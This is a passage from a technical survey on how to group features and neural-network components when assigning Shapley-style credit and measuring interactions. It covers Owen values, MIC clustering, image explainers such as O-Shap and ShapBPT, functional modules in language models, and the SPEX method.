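The simplest way to value a group is to add up its members' Shapley values. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) does this after clustering columns by dependence, and notes that a group can reach the top ten when none of its members does. But *groupShapley* (2021) points out that the sum generally differs from the group's Shapley value in the quotient game. Summing also requires calculating every individual value first.

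The second method is to calculate Shapley values in the quotient game. This takes far less computation, but gives no credit to individual members.

The third method is a coalition value such as the Owen value, which credits each member of a group and gives the same group totals as the quotient game. Computing one member's credit takes on the order of 2ᵐ⁺ᵍ steps, where m is the number of groups and g is the size of the member's group. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends such a value for a fraud detector with several warning signals from one line of evidence. In an example from *Why Groups Matter* (2024), the Owen value and two ungrouped methods all gave reasonable credits to single columns, but the Owen value did better for groups.

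Different coalition values can divide the same group's credit differently. The two-step Shapley value first divides what the group achieves alone, then splits what it gains from the other groups equally among its members. In the earlier example, the network needs C and at least one of A and B, and the groups are {A, C} and {B}. The two-step value gives A and C ½ each, while the Owen value gives them ¼ and ¾ because it also counts C's ability to work with B. Both rules give the group a total of 1, so a researcher who reports credits for members should say which rule produced them.

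### What independent groups guarantee

If the groups are independent of one another, the marginal and conditional quotient games are identical, no matter how columns within a group depend on each other. This is because the quotient game reveals or hides only whole groups, and the revealed groups carry no information about the hidden ones, so conditioning on them makes no difference.

Group credits and the interactions between groups are therefore the same in both games. Group credits also become stable, because the limit on conditional credits now applies to marginal credits too. These results hold whatever the model's form. In the income example, a group containing both columns gets 2z from either model in either game.

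Adding up single credits works less well. The two games give the same sums if the model is also a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the sums can differ without this assumption. In a simple version of their example, columns A, B and C each average zero, A is a copy of B, C is independent of both, and the model outputs B × C. In the conditional game, A can replace B, so the credits match those of the network that needs C and either A or B. The table gives these credits as shares of the prediction.

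| Method | A | B | C | Total for {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, conditional game | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values, marginal game | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Quotient game, either version | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The extra assumption is also unhelpful for studying interactions, because if a model is a sum over groups, every interaction between groups in the marginal game is zero. *Shapley Sets* (2023) looks for such groups by decomposing the model's function instead of clustering the data. This makes credit easy to calculate but puts all the interactions inside groups, so a good partition for assigning credit can be useless for measuring interactions between groups.

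A group's total credit can be stable even when its members' credits are not. Miroshnikov and colleagues guarantee a stable credit for a member only if it is alone in its group or the group's members are independent of each other. Clustering by dependence puts dependent members together, so the guarantee is missing where it is most needed. In a clustering tree, group totals are guaranteed to be stable at the height where the groups become independent of each other and at every height above it.

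This also means that stability can't determine the number of groups. Merging independent groups always gives independent groups, and one group containing every column is perfectly stable but explains nothing.

Real groups are rarely independent, but a weaker result still holds when some dependence remains. Two models have similar marginal group credits if they agree both on real data and on artificial data that combines whole groups from different people. Grouping helps because these combinations never split a group. Miroshnikov and colleagues expect the two games to agree approximately when dependence is weak, but they give no formula for how much the games can differ at a given level of dependence.

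### Clustering by mutual information

To find nearly independent groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues use the *maximal information coefficient* (MIC). They divide the scatter plot of two data columns into a grid and measure how much knowing a point's grid row reduces uncertainty about its grid column. They then divide this mutual information by the logarithm of the number of grid rows or grid columns, whichever is smaller. The MIC is the highest result over all grids. It is at most 1, and is zero only if the two data columns are independent. The distance between two data columns is 1 − MIC, and the distance between two groups is the average over all pairs with one member from each group.

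One experiment compared MIC with absolute correlation on seven artificial columns. The first column held random numbers, and the next three held their squares, sines and halves, each with noise added. The fifth was unrelated to the others, and the last two held the coordinates of points on a noisy circle. With a cut at 0.7, MIC recovered the three true groups. Absolute correlation grouped only the random numbers with their halves and left the other five columns ungrouped. The choice of similarity measure can therefore determine whether the independence assumption is approximately true.

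MIC compares only two columns at a time, so it can miss dependence among three or more, and more data would not fix this. Suppose A and B are coin flips and C records whether they match. Every pair is independent, so clustering by MIC would leave all three in separate groups. But A and B together determine C, so the groups are not independent in the sense the theorem requires.

### Tests on trained models

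Miroshnikov and colleagues tested stability on artificial data with three columns. A and B were nearly identical, C was independent of both, and the target was 3 × B × C plus a little noise. They first trained two types of boosted-tree model on the same 25,000 examples. The two models made similar predictions, but one did not use A and the other relied on it heavily.

They then trained five models of one type on versions of the data with different amounts of noise in A and B, and compared each with the true formula. The table gives root-mean-square differences between marginal credits. For scale, the predictions have a typical size of 1.37.

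| Comparison | Predictions | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of model | 0.09 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.052 |
| Model trained without noise, true formula | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
| Model trained with the most noise, true formula | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

Without noise, the model could not identify which of the two columns mattered, and the credit for each was off by about half the size of a typical prediction. But the credit for the pair was off by less than 3%. This is strong evidence that the theorem is useful in practice when the right groups are known.

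They did not test a bad partition, but its effect is easy to calculate. The next table shows marginal credits as shares of the prediction, treating A and B as exact copies.

| Groups | Column the model uses with C | Credit to the first group | Credit to the second group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C} | B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {A, B} and {C} | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {A, C} and {B} | B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
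| {A, C} and {B} | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two models that always make the same prediction have the same credits and interaction under the good partition, but their interactions are 1 and 0 under the bad one. The improvement therefore comes from grouping the dependent columns together, and having fewer groups is not enough.

The second dataset was real, with 20 columns about credit card clients and whether they defaulted. Cutting the MIC tree at 0.49 gave 12 groups, one of which contained six monthly bill amounts. Grouping reduced the number of subsets from about a million to about 4,000, each averaged over 500 clients. The credit limit ranked above each individual bill column but below the bill columns as a group.

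This dataset also provides one of the few direct tests of how the number of groups affects credits. Miroshnikov and colleagues trained a second model and compared the two models' credits with 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups. At every setting, the credits differed less for groups than for single columns. With 6 groups, the total difference in group credits roughly equaled the difference in the models' predictions. As a group of four columns merged into larger groups, the difference in credits for its individual columns grew.

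Some of this improvement would occur with any partition. Each model's credits add up to its prediction minus an average, and the two models' predictions are similar, so the differences between their credits nearly cancel when summed over all 20 columns and would partly cancel even within random groups. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much the clustering contributed, but the experiment did not include one.

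### Image segments merged by model score

Images offer a different test, because an explainer can divide the same picture into segments in many ways. h-SHAP, a hierarchical method from *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), divides an image into a few parts, calculates their Shapley values, and subdivides only the parts that matter. This reduces computation but assumes that an uninformative area contains only uninformative pieces, which can be false if two pieces have opposite effects. The parts are normally fixed rectangles, though according to the paper the division could depend on the data.

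*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* builds its segments from the image and the model's response. The method, called O-Shap, has three steps:

1. Use an edge detector to divide the image into small segments.
2. Show the model each segment alone, with everything else masked, and merge neighboring segments that get similar scores. Repeat until the whole image is one segment, which usually takes four or five levels.
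3. Calculate Owen values on the resulting hierarchy.

The table compares it with plain SHAP and h-SHAP on images from ImageNet-S50, a set with hand-drawn object outlines. The model is ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline (mIoU) | 0.2780 | 0.2248 | 0.3375 |
| Share of credit inside the object | 0.5659 | 0.4779 | 0.5692 |
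| Agreement with the object's bounding box | 0.6149 | 0.4937 | 0.4707 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap overlaps best with the outline but has the worst bounding-box score of the three, and its advantage in the second row is negligible. A hierarchy also does not seem to help by itself, since h-SHAP scored below plain SHAP on all three quality measures.

These measures don't establish that O-Shap explains the model better. A classifier may recognize a boat partly by the water around it. An accurate explanation would then credit the water and score lower for it, while a method that merely outlined the largest object would score well. The paper lists a more direct test, which measures how the prediction changes when parts of the image are altered, but doesn't include it in the results table.

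It is also unclear how much the segmentation contributed. The paper compares O-Shap's segments with rectangles and with patches of similar color only through example heatmaps. Plain SHAP differs from O-Shap in both the grouping and the rule for dividing credit, so we can't tell from the scores in the table how much each difference mattered.

The theoretical argument for O-Shap also has a gap. O-Shap is meant to ensure that a model that recognizes an object in one segment also recognizes it in any larger segment containing that one. The proof treats the score of a merged segment as the average of its parts' scores. Suppose two segments each score 0.4 alone and a fully masked image scores 0. The proof then gives the merged segment a score of 0.4, which means an interaction of −0.4. If the segments contributed independently, the merged score would be 0.8. If they interfered with each other,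 it might be 0.1, and the object would no longer count as recognized in the larger segment. The proof therefore assumes a particular interaction between every pair of merged segments, but that interaction has to be measured.

Merging parts by their separate scores can also group the wrong ones. If the model recognizes a bicycle only when both the frame and the wheels are visible, then the frame, the wheels and the sky each score close to zero alone. The scores therefore give no basis for merging the frame with the wheels before merging it with the sky.

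### Image segments merged by color

The ShapBPT method of Rashid and colleagues builds its tree without consulting the model. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighboring regions with the smallest distance, which is

(color range)² × area × √perimeter

where all three quantities refer to the merged region, and the squared range is summed over the color channels. The explainer then works down this tree as SHAP's partition explainer does, and divides any leftover credit equally within each region.

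This explains why a tree based on the data can help. Dividing credit equally does little harm if a region's pixels deserve similar credit, and neighboring pixels of similar color often do. A region that follows the object's edge also takes fewer splits to reach than one built from rectangles, so the explainer needs fewer evaluations.

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangular tree, LIME (which fits a simple model to randomly masked segments) and several gradient-based methods. They ran seven experiments on classifiers, an object detector, a face-attribute model and an anomaly detector. The comparison with the rectangular tree is the most useful for judging groups, because both methods apply the same credit formula with the same number of evaluations. Two of the four scores measure fidelity to the model by adding or removing pixels in order of credit and recording how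 fast the output changes.

Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT did better than the rectangular tree on all four scores, and even with 100 evaluations, it beat most other methods. On 574 images classified by ResNet50, however, the rectangular tree was slightly better when adding pixels, while ShapBPT was better when removing them.

One experiment used an artificial model whose output was the share of the object's pixels that were visible. ShapBPT beat the rectangular tree at every number of evaluations tested, and the rectangular tree needed many more evaluations to catch up. However, this model has no interactions, so both trees would give identical credits if the explainer could split them completely. The experiment therefore shows that a good tree finds the object faster, but it can't show which tree handles interactions better.

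In a user study, 20 graduate students each ranked explanations of four images. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of the rankings and the rectangular tree first in 6%. The students said they liked the crisp, uncluttered maps. That is a reason to use ShapBPT for presentation, but it is not evidence that the maps are accurate.

### Changing the distance or the linkage

Rashid and colleagues also tested the distance formula directly, on 100 images with 100 evaluations each. They removed one term at a time and measured how much the overlap with the object changed, both on average over all cutoffs for what counts as important and at the best cutoff.

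| Distance | Average overlap | Best overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Without perimeter | −2.65% | −3.78% |
| Without color | −12.61% | −24.40% |

Without color, the tree no longer depends on what the image contains, so the second row comes close to testing whether the data matter at all. The area term stayed in throughout, because removing it produces unbalanced trees, which need far more evaluations. The test measures only overlap, not how much the credits changed or whether they became less faithful to the model.

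Neither this test nor the credit card experiment varies the linkage, which can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of five components on a line, single linkage put 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3 in one group, while complete linkage separated 0 and 1 from the rest. If a network succeeds only when the components at 1 and 2.1 are both on, single linkage gives all the credit to the group that contains them, and the interaction between the two groups is zero. Complete linkage puts them in different groups, so each group gets half the credit and the interaction is 1. Anyone who reports group interactions could check whether they depend on the linkage by clustering the same distances with two linkages and rerunning the ablations.

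### From inputs to heads and features

The stability theorem is hard to transfer to heads and features, because activations in successive layers depend on each other causally.

Suppose head a's activation determines head b's, and b's determines whether the model succeeds. In the table, success is 1 and the average result when nothing is known is 0.

| Method | v(∅) | v(a) | v(b) | v(ab) | Interaction |
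|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Conditional game | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Under ablation, each head is useless without the other. In the conditional game, knowing either activation is enough to predict the result, so the heads look redundant. According to the theorem, the two games agree for independent groups, but here they give interactions with opposite signs. Ablation is better for finding out how the network works. It resembles the marginal game when the replacement activation comes from a random prompt, except that later heads recompute their outputs.

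Grouping whole chains across layers would remove some of this dependence. Suppose one group of heads processes a name, another processes a country, and the prompts pair names and countries at random. The two groups could then be nearly independent, but a later head that combines the name with the country would depend on both. Adding that head to either group would make that group dependent on the other, and putting it in a third group would make the third group dependent on both. Groups can be independent only if nothing inside the network combines their results, and researchers studying interactions often want to find the places where results are combined.

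The image methods also rely on neighboring pixels of the same color usually belonging to the same object. Heads have no such neighbors, and heads that are active on the same inputs often have different effects, so dividing credit equally among them is riskier. O-Shap's merging rule needs only one run per head, with all the others off. That would be simple to do, but a language model with only one head on would rarely produce anything meaningful, and the two heads in a chain would both score zero, like heads that do nothing.

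The finding most likely to carry over is that a group's total credit is more dependable than the split among its members. Sparse autoencoders would be a good place to test this, because two autoencoders trained on the same activations can divide one concept among different features, much as the boosted-tree models divided credit between A and B. If the analogy holds, credit should differ less between the two autoencoders for matching feature families than for matching single features or for random groups of the same sizes as the families.

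A researcher can check how much dependence between groups affects the measured interactions by changing the replacement activations. One set of ablations could take them from random prompts, and another from prompts that share the template or topic, which partly approximates the conditional game. If the groups were independent, both sets would give the same interactions on average. If an interaction changes sign between the sets, its value depends on the ablation method as well as the network, and the researcher should report both results.

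## Should groups match functional roles?

A group's credit can be stable even if nobody can say what the group does. Many researchers also want each group to match a functional role, such as finding a name or copying it to the output. But people use "functional role" in at least three senses, and the senses can lead to different groups even in a circuit of three heads.

### Three meanings of a functional role

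Suppose a feeder head finds the right name in a sentence and passes it on. A main head copies the name to the output, and a backup head copies it only when the main head is off. The answer is right as long as the feeder and at least one of the two copying heads are on.

If sharing a role means responding to the same prompts, the feeder and the main head belong together, because both are active on ordinary prompts and the backup is not. If it means having the same effect, the main head and the backup belong together, because both write the name to the output. If it means being jointly needed for one step, all three heads belong together when that step is getting the name from the sentence to the output.

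| A role means | Groups | Interaction between groups | What a researcher might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to the same thing | {feeder, main} and {backup} | 0 | The backup adds nothing |
| Having the same effect | {main, backup} and {feeder} | +1 | Copying depends on the feeder |
| Being jointly needed for one step | {feeder, main, backup} | None to measure | The group is essential |

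The last row depends on how finely we divide the task. If copying counts as a separate step, its group is {main, backup}, which is also the group of components with the same effect.

Components that respond to the same thing are roughly similar upstream, and components that have the same effect are similar downstream. Xu found that what a head attends to may also not match what it does during training. In two models, ablating the heads that later attend to the start of the text did damage about two billion training tokens before that attention pattern formed. At one checkpoint, heads that focused sharply on the previous token had no detectable function.

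### Do clusters of neurons have functions?

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, asked whether trained networks divide into groups at all. They treated neurons as nodes, used the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link, and split each network into 12 groups by spectral clustering. They scored the result with the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (strength of links leaving the group) / (total link strength of its members)

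A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. In the modularity example, four heads had links of 0.9 within pairs and 0.1 between them. Each pair has a total link strength of 2.2, of which 0.4 leaves the pair, so the n-cut is 0.4/2.2 + 0.4/2.2 = 0.36. Forming two groups that each take one head from each pair raises it to 1.82.

Training lowered the n-cut of most networks, meaning they became more clusterable. That could happen just because training makes some weights much larger than others, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered again. Small networks trained with dropout or pruning, which removes weak connections, were typically more clusterable than their shuffled versions, often more than all 50 of them. Large image classifiers trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. Exceptions included mid-sized image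 classifiers that became more clusterable with training only if they were pruned.

In one experiment, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network can do this by processing each half separately and then combining the results. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks trained on two images of the same digit, though their n-cuts were not lower. Separate subtasks may therefore encourage separate groups, but the n-cut does not measure whether each group handles one half.

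Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the groups more directly. They clustered image classifiers by weights and by correlations, either across the whole network or one layer at a time. They then compared the part of each group in a given layer with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from that layer, using two kinds of measure:

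- *Importance* is how much accuracy falls when the group is off.
- *Coherence* is how consistently the neurons respond to some feature of the input. The main test generates an image that excites the whole group as much as possible and records the total activation. Two other tests measure whether the group is specific to one class of image.

They converted each group's rank among the random sets into a percentile p, with low values for high importance or coherence, and averaged −ln p across groups. This average is 0.98 by chance, rises when unusually many groups rank near the top, and can reach at most about 3.7. To describe the typical group, they also calculated 2x/(x + μ), where x is the group's score and μ is the average score of the random sets. This equals 1 if the group is no different from random. The ranges below cover all four ways of clustering.

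| Network | Importance, top groups (chance 0.98) | Importance, typical group (random 1) | Image test, top groups (chance 0.98) | Image test, typical group (random 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 1.21–1.36 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 1.02–1.10 | 0.93–1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 1.00–2.67 | 0.87–1.38 |
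| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 1.72–1.90 | 1.04–1.08 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.87–2.23 | 1.05–1.10 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | – | – |

Clustering found more highly important groups than expected by chance, but VGG-16 was the only network in which the typical group was more important than a random set under every method. A researcher who clusters a network can therefore expect only a few groups to matter a lot. Ablation may also understate the importance of some groups, because removing a group has little effect if another part of the network can do the same job.

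The image test is more favorable, but its two highest results, 2.34 and 2.67, are less convincing. They came from clustering neurons by correlation, and one image will naturally excite correlated neurons together. The results from clustering by weights alone, such as 2.23 for VGG-19, don't have this problem.

The groups rarely matched classes. Ablating a group usually affected the classes more evenly than ablating a random set did, so someone looking for a group that recognizes cats would probably not find one. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups perform subtasks not specific to one class, but their method does not identify those subtasks.

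Forcing a network to be clusterable doesn't ensure that its groups match functional roles. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability lowers accuracy and leaves the modules without meaningful roles. Filan and colleagues lost little accuracy with a similar penalty, but they used a very small network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) did find clear roles. There, community detection separated the parts of game-playing networks that control horizontal and vertical movement, but those networks had simple tasks and training that encouraged modules.

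### Modules in language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, started with expected roles and looked for the neurons responsible for them. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains. For each task, they compared pairs of problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to select the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

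They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with values from the alternative problem and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

| Source of the neurons | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All domains | 25.9% | 2.5% |

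These differences are large, and shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain them. GPT-2, which handles the words but can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. However, the study clustered tasks rather than neurons, and a domain such as formal reasoning is much broader than a step in a circuit.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and a collection of texts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons was highly active on its own group of texts. A language model then gave the groups names such as "Algorithmic Programming". With 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier identified a text's category from the groups' average activations 82.4% of the time. But k-means groups reached 79.1%, so a partition can predict topics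 well without being the right one. The evaluation also didn't include ablation, so the names describe when the neurons are active rather than what they do.

A third approach looks for roles in the model's responses to its training data. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, calculated the *susceptibility* of each attention head in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, to individual tokens in context:

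χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w is the model's weights, which vary slightly around their trained values, φ is a quantity tied to one head, ℓ is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss. The susceptibility is therefore large when φ changes along with how well the model predicts that token in particular. Each token gets a list of susceptibilities, one per head.

Clustering 780,000 tokens by their lists of susceptibilities gave 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting were in different clusters, while letters used as variables after a multiplication sign were in the same cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a sparse-autoencoder feature from a larger model, Pythia-70M. A perfect match was unlikely because several features are usually active on a token, but each token could join only one cluster. The clusters also remained cohesive when Gordon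 and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

These groups contain tokens rather than components, so they suggest which roles the model distinguishes but not which heads fill them. A researcher could group heads from the same numbers by comparing how each pair responds across all 780,000 tokens, then ablate each group.

### The case for functional groups

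The main advantage of functional groups is that their interactions are easy to interpret. If one group finds the state and another names its capital, a positive interaction suggests that naming the capital depends on finding the state. If each group contained parts of both steps, the same interaction value would be much harder to explain.

Matching groups to functional roles works only if the groups' names are accurate. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) started with a concept and selected the five heads in a Gemma model whose outputs aligned best with the concept's direction. Reversing the sign of the "French" heads' outputs cut the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%, which supports the name. Doing the same to the "San Francisco" heads led the model to include New York City and London in a list of Californian cities.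 That group apparently affects much more than one city, so a researcher who relied on its name could misread its interactions. The best remedy is to ablate groups on varied prompts before naming them.

Ablating a functional group is also easy to interpret, because it removes one ability. When Han and colleagues ablated language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their reasoning abilities. Ablating physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Neuroscientists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part harms one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. It is stronger evidence than a single ablation, since one task might suffer just because it is more fragile.

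The separation is rarely complete, though. The social-reasoning neurons had only four times as much effect on their own domain as on the others. So researchers should also report the effect on other tasks, which takes more runs but doesn't require new groups.

Named roles also make models easier to compare. Head 7 of layer 10 in one model has no particular counterpart in another, but both models may have heads for retrieving facts. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) assigned heads to preset cognitive functions and found a similar organization in different models, with retrieval heads mostly in the middle layers and mathematics heads more often in later ones. Researchers can compare unnamed groups across models only by running the same ablation tests on each model.

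### When roles change with the task

A component's role can depend on the task, so a partition that fits one task may not fit another. Han and colleagues found only 12.9% overlap between the top neurons for tasks in the same domain, so a group of "arithmetic neurons" chosen on addition may leave out many that matter for multiplication.

The usual solution is to define roles for one task at a time. "Copies the name in this type of sentence" is a narrower claim than "copies names", but it is easier to test. However, each task then has its own partition, and interactions measured under different partitions are not directly comparable.

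### When one component has several roles

A partition puts each component in only one group, but many components seem to have several roles. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) found attention patterns suggesting that some heads have more than one behavior. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across tasks. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes task-specific subnetworks alongside computation that the tasks share. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each neuron to one module is a simplification.

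Letting groups overlap creates false interactions. Suppose one head does the whole task, and a researcher puts it in both groups G and H because it has two roles. The other members of both groups do nothing. The measured interaction between G and H then depends on whether the shared head is on or off when only one of the groups is on.

| Rule for the shared head | Both groups on | Only G on | Only H on | Both off | Interaction |
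|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On if either group is on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Off if either group is off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The groups look redundant under one rule and interdependent under the other, although only one head is doing anything. Putting shared components in a group of their own fixes this. Han and colleagues did something similar when they mapped neurons to layers, with a separate category for neurons that matter in two or more domains. Four roles can produce up to 15 groups, one for each combination of roles, which is still manageable, but ten roles could produce 1,023.

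Another solution is to divide the components themselves. Suppose neuron 1 carries a + b and neuron 2 carries a − b, and one task needs a while another needs b. Later layers can recover a by averaging the two neurons and b by taking half their difference. Switching off neuron 1 disrupts both signals. But removing the direction in which both neurons rise together eliminates a and leaves b unaffected, so the two functions are separate even though each neuron serves both.

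Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this in recurrent networks, which update an internal state over time. One task was to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for two parts of the network's state where ablating each part would harm a different task. Their index of double dissociation is higher when each ablation harms its own task and spares the other.

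| What they ablated in networks using the tanh function | Index |
|---|---|
| Neurons, assigned by how much they vary in each task | 0.00 |
| Neurons, after a search for a better assignment | 0.08 |
| Directions, after rotating the neurons' axes | 0.37 |
| Directions that need not be at right angles | 0.47 |

In these networks, grouping whole neurons by role would fail however good the clustering was. This isn't true of all networks, since those using the softplus activation function scored 0.59 even with whole neurons. Saha and colleagues also separated syntax from meaning in language models, but they tested this by checking which sentences were close together, not by ablation. In every case they chose the two functions in advance, so the method can test whether those functions are separable but can't identify which functions a network has. For an unfamiliar model, sparse-autoencoder features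 are a more natural starting point, because researchers don't have to specify the functions before training.

### When expected roles hide unexpected ones

Researchers who start from a list of roles can easily miss components that don't fit it. Amer and Maul (2019) point out in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* that people usually understand the problems networks solve too poorly to divide them into meaningful subproblems. Any list of roles for a language model is therefore likely to have gaps.

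Wang found a 30-head community in GPT-2 small that accounts for far more of the model's copying from earlier text than the five heads already known for that behavior. Ablating most of the other members individually has almost no effect, so a search for heads with the expected behavior would have missed them. The community also contains two of the three name movers, so it doesn't match a single named role.

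Xu's results support the same point. Clusters of heads agreed only weakly with known types of attention head. In four tests on ordinary models, the adjusted Rand index was between 0.18 and 0.35, even though Xu had chosen the number of clusters to get the best match. Yet ablating the group selected in each test did more damage than ablating random heads. One of these groups, in Pythia 1B, had nine heads, six of which fit none of the known types, and ablating it lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 27.9% to 21.1%.

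Expected roles are sometimes right. When Han and colleagues clustered their 46 tasks by shared neurons, without using the domain labels, the clusters matched their four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Researchers who start from expected roles can also check whether their list is complete by putting all the leftover components in an extra group and ablating it. If this does a lot of damage, the list is missing roles.

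### Groups chosen to interact as little as possible

The most fundamental objection is that grouping components by role may not give the simplest summary of a network. Suppose a model answers questions about colors and dates. Each topic has its own detector head and writer head, and each pair adds 1 to the score when both of its heads are on.

| Groups | First group on | Second group on | Both on | Interaction |
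|---|---|---|---|---|
| {both detectors} and {both writers} | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| {color heads} and {date heads} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Grouping by role shows that writing depends on detecting, while grouping by topic gives two parts whose effects add up. If 30 groups had no interactions between them, 31 measurements would be enough to predict all 1.07 billion combinations. Such a grouping would be an excellent summary even if nobody could name any of the groups.

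But such a partition may only have moved the interactions inside its groups, so the number and size of the groups need limits. Finding one also requires some knowledge of the interactions, which grouping was supposed to make easier to measure. The loss Hessian gives a rough estimate of them, but it can miss backup components.

### Which groups for which purpose

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to do with the groups.

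| Purpose | Suitable groups |
|---|---|
| Explain the steps of a known task | Components with the same effect on that task, named after ablation |
| Remove an ability | Everything the ability can use, including backups |
| Find backups | Components that can have the same effect, tested against each other |
| Predict the result of many ablations | Groups with weak interactions between them, named or not |
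| Compare models | Roles defined by the same tasks and tests in each model |
| Explore an unfamiliar model | Groups from data without preset roles, plus one for leftovers |

Grouping components by what they respond to is useful mainly as a first pass for the case in the last row, because it gives little information about what an ablation will do.

A researcher can also partition the same components in two ways, since each partition can reveal something the other misses. In the example with colors and dates, the +2 between detectors and writers shows that the steps depend on each other, and the 0 between topics suggests that each topic has its own chain. Measuring every pair of 30 groups takes only minutes, so a second partition adds little time.

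## When is it better to search over single components?

Grouping saves measurements by reducing the number of components. The main alternative keeps every component separate and assumes that only a few interactions are large. A researcher ablates random sets of components, records the score each time, and looks for a short list of interactions that explains all the scores. This requires no partition, so no interaction is missed because its components were grouped together.

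### The Fourier form of the value function

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, rewrite v as a sum with one term for every set of components T:

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|

The factor (−1)^|S∩T| is 1 if an even number of T's members are on and −1 if an odd number are on. The coefficient F(T) is half the difference between the average scores in these two situations. These are the coefficients for the three kinds of head pairs introduced at the start:

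| Two heads that are | F(∅) | F(a) | F(b) | F(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| redundant | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| independent | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| a chain | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

Multiplying F(ab) by four gives the interactions of −1, 0 and +1. With more than two components, 4F(ab) is the interaction between a and b averaged over every on-off setting of the others. About half of the other components are off in most of those settings, so this average can differ from the interaction measured with the rest of the model on.

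A network with n components has 2ⁿ coefficients. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero (sparsity) and that the large ones belong to small sets of components (low degree).

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX chooses its ablations so that each large coefficient leaves a recognizable pattern in the scores:

1. Give each component a random code of eight binary digits.
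2. Go through all 256 eight-digit binary numbers. For each one, switch on the components whose codes share an odd number of 1s with it, and record the score.
3. Apply a small Fourier transform to the 256 scores. This gives 256 totals, called bins. Each coefficient F(T) falls into one bin, which depends on the codes of T's members. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.
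4. Choose a set P of components and repeat the 256 runs with every member of P flipped from on to off or from off to on. If a bin contains one large F(T), its total changes sign when P includes an odd number of T's members.
5. Repeat step 4 with other choices of P, and work out T from the pattern of sign changes.
6. Do all this with three sets of random codes. Whenever one set reveals a coefficient, subtract it from the bins of all three, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin.

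In step 5, if T were a single head out of 1,024, ten choices of P would identify it, each revealing one binary digit of the head's number. For larger sets, Kang and colleagues take the choices of P from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications. This takes about t·log₂n choices, and they set t to 5. In the simplest version, decoding is guaranteed to work if the size of T plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, so it can handle three wrong signs for a pair of heads but none for a set of five. The version they use also considers how clear each sign is, so it can often correct more errors.

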